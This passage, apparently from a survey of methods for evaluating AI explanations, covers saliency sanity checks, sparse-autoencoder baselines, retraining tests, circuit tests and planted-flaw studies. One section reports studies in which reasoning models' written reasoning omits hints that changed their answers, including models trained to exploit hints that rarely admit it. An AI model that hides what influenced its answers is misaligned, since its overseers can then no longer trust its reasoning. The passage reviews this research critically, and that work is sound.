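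### When a good map should stay the same

The tests assume that a correct map of the trained network would look different from a correct map of the random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question this. In a picture of a handwritten digit, everything except the digit is black, so a good map of a trained classifier should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit for the same reason, so both maps could be correct and still look the same. Many ImageNet photographs pose a similar problem because they show one object in the centre.

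Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the right maps should differ between trained and random networks. In one, they trained a network to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation's map of an intact digit looked clearly different for the trained and random networks. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both objects. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed.

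Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the network, at least in some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, so their evidence doesn't show how large the dependence is. This finding also doesn't help someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs who gets much the same map from a network with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method is useless for debugging if it doesn't depend on the model. They conclude that a carefully designed version of the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

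*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives further reasons why a good map might change little when a network's weights are randomized. Randomizing from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to remain influential when the weights above it are random. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the chance that the stronger group raises a neuron's input and the weaker group raises it even more is at most about 3%.

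Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. The network's behaviour had changed only partly, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed completely.

### Why noise gets the best score

A method can also pass without explaining anything. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, the structural similarity index is

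$$\text{SSIM}=L\cdot\frac{k+2c_{AB}}{k+v_A+v_B},$$

where $L$ compares the patches' average scores and is 1 if they are equal, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the two patches, $c_{AB}$ is their covariance and $k$ is a small constant. Identical patches score 1, and a method does well in the randomisation test if its score is low. If both variances are 1 and $k=0.01$, the fraction is 1 for identical patches and only 0.005 for patches with no covariance.

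Binder and colleagues prove that, when the averages are fixed and the covariances aren't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected absolute score. A program that doesn't use the network and draws fresh random numbers for each map has zero covariance, so it gets this lowest score. The gradients of deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so the gradient's good score may come partly from noise rather than from sensitivity to what the network learned.

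Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring parts of a picture and measures how far the network's output falls. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. Guided backpropagation beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs, also beat those three. This doesn't prove that the methods that did better are more faithful, because blurred pictures, like scrambled ones, are unfamiliar to the network. But two reasonable tests ranked the methods very differently, so neither ranking is safe to rely on alone.

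None of these critics rejects the requirement that an explanation should change when the relevant part of the computation changes. If a method's maps stay the same when a correct map would have to change, the method is unsuitable for that task. Binder and colleagues would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects the maps. A larger effect doesn't make one method better than another, and passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness because pure noise passes too.

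### A dead salmon and a random language model

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some spots in its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test of this kind on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activity over the words in each. They then summarised each layer's activity by its main directions of variation and tested whether each direction correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, as about five in every 100 tests on pure noise will. A probe trained on the activity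 also predicted the opinion better than guessing.

A correction for the number of tests should remove the correlations, and the researchers left it out to show what happens without one. The correction doesn't deal with the probe in the same way, because a random network still turns different words into different patterns of activity, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The information is real, but the network only passed it on from the input.

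To find out what training added, the researchers propose comparing the trained network with many random ones. Let $T$ be the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the results of the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the p-value from being 0, which avoids the false alarms that CriticAL's filter can raise when it uses too few simulations. The critic still has to correct for the number of tests, so testing 12 layers at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks.

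In a test with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about opinions, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

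The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the final layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layer. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings, and someone who compared the later layers only with guessing would have credited those layers with it.

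What the test measures depends on the null model. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added anything. Outperforming either null model still doesn't show that the network uses the information, or that no other explanation fits.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

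Sparse autoencoders are harder to test this way because researchers rarely know which features a language model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first generated artificial activations from known features. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 features, which were random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The researchers trained four autoencoder designs on these activations and counted how many true features each one recovered.

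When some features were much more common than others, as researchers believe they are in real models, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activity. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance, so an autoencoder can evidently rebuild the activity well from the wrong features.

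Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, mainly Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the original activity. The researchers made three partly random baselines. The first fixed the decoder at random directions, the second let the decoder move only a limited distance from its random starting point, and the third fixed the encoder directions at random. Training adjusted the other parts as usual.

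To score interpretability, a language model described a feature and then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.87 for the baseline, while guessing would give 0.5. Probing measures how well one or a few features can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. The best baseline scored 0.69 on this test, and the trained autoencoder scored 0.72. Editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the city's language. Here the best baseline scored 0.73, and the trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

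However, different baselines produced those figures, as the results for one design (BatchTopK) show:

| | Fully trained | Random decoder | Decoder near random start | Random encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

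No baseline matched the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 on one-feature probing, and in 20 of 30 on editing. The random encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is therefore too strong, although many of the gaps are surprisingly small.

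The baseline with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance of an arbitrary feature lying that close to any of the 73,728 random starting points. But a direction doesn't have to reach a feature to represent part of it. If a starting direction $w$ is at right angles to a feature $f$, and both have length 1, training can move it to

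$$0.8\,w+0.6\,f,$$

which stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline could therefore have learned a good deal. The objection probably doesn't account for the whole result, because a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, still gave 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing.

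### Whether the benchmarks can tell the difference

A small gap between a trained autoencoder and a partly random one can mean that training had little effect, or that the benchmark is poor at measuring what training achieved. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. A difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 on one-feature probing or 0.016 on interpretability. If the noise was similar in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, their gap of 0.03 on probing could be noise, but their gap of 0.03 on interpretability probably wasn't.

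Chanin also saved autoencoders at many points during training, from barely trained to fully trained. A good benchmark should generally give higher scores as training goes on, but two benchmarks gave lower scores at some settings. One, *spurious correlation removal*, trains a probe on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the tester removes the features linked to sex. The other, *targeted probe perturbation*, removes the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that the probes for other classes still work. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal gave a perfect autoencoder a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

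Korznikov and colleagues didn't rely on either of these. Their probing benchmark did better in Chanin's tests on artificial data, where its scores generally rose as recovery of the true features improved. The most reliable benchmark was a larger version of it, with 113 data sets instead of five, but even that had trouble separating close variants of one design, which people developing autoencoders usually need to compare.

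In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the metrics they tested on image networks reliably separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The first uses pictures that people have labelled with concepts, such as a bird's striped belly. For each concept, a program looks for a small group of features that are active on the pictures with that label and inactive on the rest. The second uses pairs of artificial pictures that differ in one respect, such as a plain belly and a striped one, and checks whether the matching features switch on or off as they should.

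This result is compatible with the near-ties that Korznikov and colleagues found, because an autoencoder whose weights are all random is easier to tell from a trained one than a baseline that has learned part of the task. The new scores also depend on human labels, which don't exist for most of what a language model represents. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric, over several runs where possible. Klotz and colleagues build a similar comparison into their matching score by subtracting an untrained autoencoder's score. Without this correction, larger autoencoders would have an unfair advantage because they have more features that could match a concept by chance.

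## Changing inputs and networks to check what an explanation predicts

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that an explanation depends on what the model learned, but not that it describes the model correctly. A more direct check is to test what the explanation predicts. If a heatmap highlights the hospital's tag on an X-ray, covering the tag should change the classifier's output more than covering an equal area of bone. If a researcher claims that a circuit produces some behaviour, switching off the circuit should end the behaviour.

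### Deleting and restoring parts of an input

A *deletion test* removes the highest-scoring parts of an input first and records how quickly the model's output falls. An *insertion test* starts with a blank or blurred input, restores the highest-scoring parts first, and records how quickly the output rises.

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90 and a blank image 0.10. Of the X-ray's four regions, A adds 0.40 to the score, B adds 0.30, C adds 0.10 and D adds nothing. A good explanation ranks them A, B, C, D, and a bad one ranks them in reverse.

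| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, A first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deletion, D first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Insertion, A first | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Insertion, D first | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

A low average score is good for deletion and a high one is good for insertion, so the good explanation does better on both tests. The tests can give conflicting results when regions duplicate each other. If A and B show the same shadow and either is enough for a score of 0.90, an explanation that ranks A first and B last does perfectly on insertion. It does badly on deletion because the score stays at 0.90 until B is also removed.

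As with scrambled pixels, however, the output may fall only because a photograph full of grey patches is unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on pictures damaged in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

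### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester runs an attribution method on every training and test picture, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures. The new networks were trained on pictures with grey patches, so if their accuracy still drops, the removed pixels probably held information that the rest did not.

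The first test used artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. A ranking that put the informative features last looked quite good without retraining. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed, which is where this ranking reaches the informative ones.

On all three collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by popular methods (the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of a picture, was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the scores before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

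Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of this to negative scores. Suppose 70% of cat pictures and 30% of dog pictures show clear whiskers. A network that treats whiskers as evidence for "cat" gives them a positive score in cat pictures and a negative one in dog pictures. ROAR removes the parts with the highest scores, so it removes the whiskers from the cat pictures but leaves them in the dog pictures. A new network trained on the altered data can then use whiskers to identify dogs and keep its accuracy high, which makes the attribution method look bad even though its scores were right.

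The original experiments give some support to this account. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods before ranking the pixels, all three did slightly better than random. Squaring removes the sign, so pixels with large negative scores are also removed. But squaring explains only a small part of the advantage of the two successful variants, and it is still unclear why they do so well.

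Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the others and then retrain. The version that needs the least computation updates only the network's last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. On three small image datasets, integrated gradients came first under every version of the keep test, whereas its rank under ROAR varied from first to last. They treat this as support for the new tests because integrated gradients should, in theory, come first. But if a test is chosen because it agrees with the theory, its results can't also be evidence for the theory. It is more reassuring that integrated gradients did no better than random on one large ImageNet network, since this shows that the new tests can produce results that go against the theory.

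Scores of zero may mean that opposite effects cancelled out. For the function $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$, integrated gradients moves both inputs together from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output stays at zero along this path, so both inputs get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

Another problem with retraining, whatever the choice of pixels, is that the explanation describes the original network, not the new one. If the original classifier relied entirely on a hospital's tag, a correct heatmap highlights the tag. A new network trained without the tag may learn to use the lungs and score just as well, and the correct heatmap then fails the test. Updating only the last layer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another fault, a "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores. A large drop in accuracy under ROAR is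 therefore better evidence about an explanation than a small drop.

### Testing an explanation in words

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) use the natural variation within a microscope slide, instead of grey patches, to change the input. They tested a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using small square patches of tissue. They wrote an explanation of the model based on its developers' analyses. It included the claims that tumour cells invading fat raise the risk score, and that well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

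One way to test a claim is to find a place on a slide where moving the square slightly brings in the feature in question, then compare the model's scores for three overlapping squares. All the tissue is real, so the squares should not contain anything unlike the model's training data.

Of the three claims, only the one about fat held up consistently. In one example, the score rose from 6 to 11 as more fat cells came into view. Bringing in healthy glands also raised the score, and the team often saw very high scores for glands elsewhere. Bringing in immune cells raised the score in the example they show, but in many other places such regions scored low. In slides about the work, Schirris and colleagues tentatively add healthy glands to the features that raise the score.

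The example with immune cells refutes the claim that immune cells always lower the score, but not the claim that they usually do. To refute the weaker claim, the tester would need a fair sample of places on the slides, and the team picked theirs by hand. Moving the square to bring in a feature also removes tissue on the opposite side, so the new feature may not be what changed the score.

Lee and colleagues call a claim about a network's internals falsifiable only if it has a stable component, predictable effects when someone changes that component, and clear criteria for success and failure. The last two requirements also apply to claims about inputs. A tester should write down beforehand what to change, on which inputs, and what result would count against the explanation. Otherwise it is too easy to excuse a failed prediction by narrowing the claim.

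Schirris and colleagues also compared whole explanations by how well they predict the model's output. A language model, GPT-4o, described each of 132 patches and then used an explanation to guess whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. These are the AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Explanation | All 132 patches | 29 most extreme patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
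| Tumour lowers the score, immune cells raise it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o predicted the model's output hardly better with the detailed explanation than with one short sentence about tumour and immune cells. GPT-4o may have been too weak to use the extra detail, and it only had to separate high scores from low ones. Still, these results provide no evidence for the extra detail. The camel explanation is a useful control because it shows what score an irrelevant explanation can get.

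### Removing and swapping activity inside a network

To test a proposed circuit, researchers cut all the other connections in the network and see whether the circuit still produces the behaviour, or cut the circuit and see whether the behaviour stops. In both cases, they must replace the missing activity that the remaining components would have received. They can use zeros, or activity from a similar text that lacks the crucial information. For example, a language model that reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. The researchers also run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, and use the activity from that run wherever they have cut a connection.

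Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. Their three strict tests each start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it:

- *Equivalence* means that the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole model. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score on an example minus the model's, each should win about half the time, so that $|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12|<0.1$.
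- *Independence* means that nothing relevant remains when the circuit is gone. The scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relation to those of the whole model.
- *Minimality* means that every connection in the circuit matters. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, which presumably do nothing useful, and measure the effect of cutting a connection in one of them. A connection in the circuit is unnecessary if cutting it has no greater effect than this.

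The tests covered six circuits. Two came from small networks compiled from known programs, so the right answer was known. The other four had been found by researchers in small trained language models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
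| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

None of the four discovered circuits fully reproduced its model's behavior. The team could also remove about half the connections from the circuit for choosing a later year without making it less faithful.

These failures refute the claim that the circuit is the complete mechanism, but not the claim that it matters. For that, Shi and colleagues have a gentler test, *sufficiency*, which compares the circuit with random ones. Let $F$ measure how far a circuit's scores are from the model's, so that lower is better. A circuit $C$ passes if the evidence shows that it beats at least 90% of random circuits $R$:

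$$P\bigl(F(C)<F(R)\bigr)\ge 0.9.$$

With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 of them. The circuits for names and years did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The other two did so when the random circuits contained up to about 30%.

A circuit passes the strict tests if the researchers fail to find a fault, so almost any circuit will pass if they use too few examples. The team did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flawed circuit. A circuit passes the sufficiency test only if the data favour it, but beating random circuits is a low standard. Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour equally well, so passing does not make a circuit the only correct account.

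The choice of replacement activity also affects the results. When the researchers used swapped activity, cutting the entire model did less damage on two tasks than cutting only the proposed circuit, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This did not happen when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

### Adding a hint to test written reasoning

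Testers can't delete a pixel from a language model's written reasoning, but they can add something to the question that is known to affect the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
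3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Work out in what share of these cases the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues put biases into prompts, for example by ordering the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer always came in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When models were trained further to exploit hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

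Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, the newest from early 2026. The hints switched the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so it doesn't simply mean that models have become more open. The scores also depend heavily on the counting method. The main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted any telltale phrase and sent only the remaining cases to other judges, gave 82.6% overall.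 For the professor hint, the main method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which method was more accurate.

The third step can also include cases where the hint had no influence, because some answers would have changed anyway. One of the six hints only reordered the options, and it produced 186 switches in almost 6,000 attempts. Telling the model that it had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation produced 650 switches and had the lowest rate of acknowledgement, 35.5%. If chance switches were as common as the switches after reordering, they would make up more than a quarter of those 650, and the model would have had no influence to acknowledge in those cases. Replacing the hint with a neutral sentence would show how many switches to expect by chance.

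### What silence about a hint means

If a hint changed a model's answer and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is at best an incomplete explanation of the answer. The omission alone doesn't show that the model intended to hide the hint, which would require that it in some sense registered the hint's influence and left it out to mislead. The model might instead have no access to what influenced it, or it might have learned to write tidy solutions that omit such things.

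The pattern of omissions is some evidence against concealment. If models left out hints to conceal improper influences, they should mention the most improper hints least often. But the models that Young tested acknowledged an answer from "unauthorized access" to the answer key 79.4% of the time, more often than they acknowledged a professor's opinion. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

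It looks more suspicious that keywords connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, but that goes further than the evidence, because the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to list their influences. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually find no mention of the hint.

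Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test fails to distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed it. One test replaces the reasoning with three dots, and another makes the model unlearn one step of the reasoning at a time. Both check whether the answer changes. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

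They also measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the original question, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the influence through the reasoning is the average of

$$p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

The question is the same in both terms and contains no hint, so any difference comes from the reasoning. With the professor hint, the difference was clearly above zero for all three small models and all three sets of questions, so the reasoning affected the answers even though it never mentioned the professor. This is compatible with the hint test's result, because a model can reach the professor's answer through arguments it would not otherwise have accepted, and a reader would still not learn where the answer came from.

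Their evidence for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled the reasoning 16 times per question and found that, with the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once for nearly 90% of questions. A model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would reach about the same figure, since $1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$, and a user normally sees only one attempt. The judge that decided whether a hint appeared was also poor, with a precision of 36% and a detection rate of 31%. The team reran the first two tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

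### Choosing between tests that disagree

Disagreement between tests is not always a sign that one of them is faulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the first feature alone lowers the output by 12, and removing each of the others lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations:

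| Scores for the four features | Average squared error in predicting single removals | Output with only the top two features | Output without the top two features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

A good explanation should score low on the first test, high on the second and low on the third. Each explanation does best on one test. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single feature but does worst on the other two tests, because the features interact.

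The example proves that such reversals can happen, but Shanklin and colleagues don't estimate how often they do. The occlusion and randomisation tests that Binder and colleagues compared also ranked real attribution methods very differently, and Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest that disagreement about written reasoning is frequent. A general rate would mean little because it would depend on which models, explanations and tests were compared.

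Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a test based on what the explanation is for. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing on existing cards together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method like SHAP divides the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting the borrowing figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

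Testing one correction at a time would suit this applicant better, but it doesn't suit every case. If a penalty applies when either of two items is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test would attribute it to neither item. The tester has to decide whether the notice is meant to divide responsibility among the items or to point out useful corrections.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, recommend using several complementary tests that match the explanation's stated aim. The tester should choose them before seeing results, because picking a favourable test afterwards is another form of the explanation hacking that Mayo describes. It is also better to report the results separately than to average them. Suppose the highlighted part of an X-ray is enough to produce the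 diagnosis, but deleting it doesn't change the diagnosis. The average score would be mediocre, but a doctor could see from the separate results that the classifier has a second source of evidence elsewhere in the image.

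## Planting a known flaw to see whether a method finds it

An intervention can refute an explanation, but it rarely shows what the right explanation would have been. A tester can get round this by building the flaw into the model. The design has four steps:

1. Train some models with a *planted flaw*, and similar models without it.
2. Confirm by experiment that the first group has the flaw and the second doesn't.
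3. Apply the method under test to all of them, or hand them to people who don't know which are flawed.
4. Count how many of the flawed models the method or the people report as flawed, and how many of the sound ones.

The check in step 2 matters because a network may ignore a tag that the tester has pasted into its training images, and a heatmap that leaves the tag dark is then correct. Counting both groups gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate, but some tests include no sound models and so can only give a detection rate. (Researchers also plant bugs in code to train critic models, since they know where the bugs are.)

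### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted flaws in image classifiers, in the study that gave the earlier example of a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray. The classifiers judged a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or told ten breeds of dog apart. The researchers added a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays, that class was children just short of puberty.

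To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a *spurious score*. The tester takes images without the signal that the network assigns to some other class, adds the signal, and counts how many move to the signal's class. If $x_c$ is the image $x$ with signal $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that went with the signal in training, the score is

$$P\bigl(f(x_c)=j\mid f(x)\ne j\bigr).$$

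If a network puts 200 hands in the other age groups and adding the tag moves 180 of them into the pre-puberty group, its score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network flawed if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. These limits make the right answer clear, but they exclude networks that rely on a signal only some of the time, and many networks in real use probably do.

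They then compared saliency maps from flawed and normal networks, using the structural similarity index:

- The *known-signal* measure compares a flawed network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- The *unknown-signal* measure compares the flawed and normal networks' maps of images without the signal. A high score is bad, because someone who has never thought of the signal and looks only at ordinary images gets no warning.
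- The *false alarm* measure compares the two networks' maps of images with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the normal network then looks as guilty as the flawed one.

As a rule of thumb, they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
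| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network's map against the tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when a flawed network was using it, but none responded much to the blur. The last row is worrying because a normal network ignores the tag, yet its maps of tagged images still resembled a map of the tag alone. For the dog pictures, the gradient's maps matched the tag-only map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted in such a map would have learned almost nothing about which network produced it.

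Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal scores that the maps do not reveal the flaw when nobody suspects the tag. The score for guided backpropagation supports this. The other three scores are harder to interpret. By the rule of thumb, they mean that flawed and normal networks produced rather different maps of ordinary images, but two normal networks with different random starting weights may differ just as much. Pairs of normal networks should therefore be compared too. Whatever that comparison shows, these maps cannot highlight the tag, because ordinary images do not contain it.

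TCAV's concept scores did better when the analyst thought to test the tag or the stripes as a concept. They distinguished flawed networks from normal ones without wrongly flagging the normal ones. But they didn't detect the blur, even when the analyst tested for it. When the analyst tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the scores for flawed and normal networks didn't differ significantly.

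The study also covered *influence functions*, which rank the training images by their effect on the network's result for a given test image. When the network was flawed and the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. This helps a tester who already thought to choose a tagged image. A common measure of such rankings is how many of the top images share the test image's class, and the flawed networks scored better on it than the normal ones.

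### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and the others didn't, and a control group saw the classifier's predictions without any explanation. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

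| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
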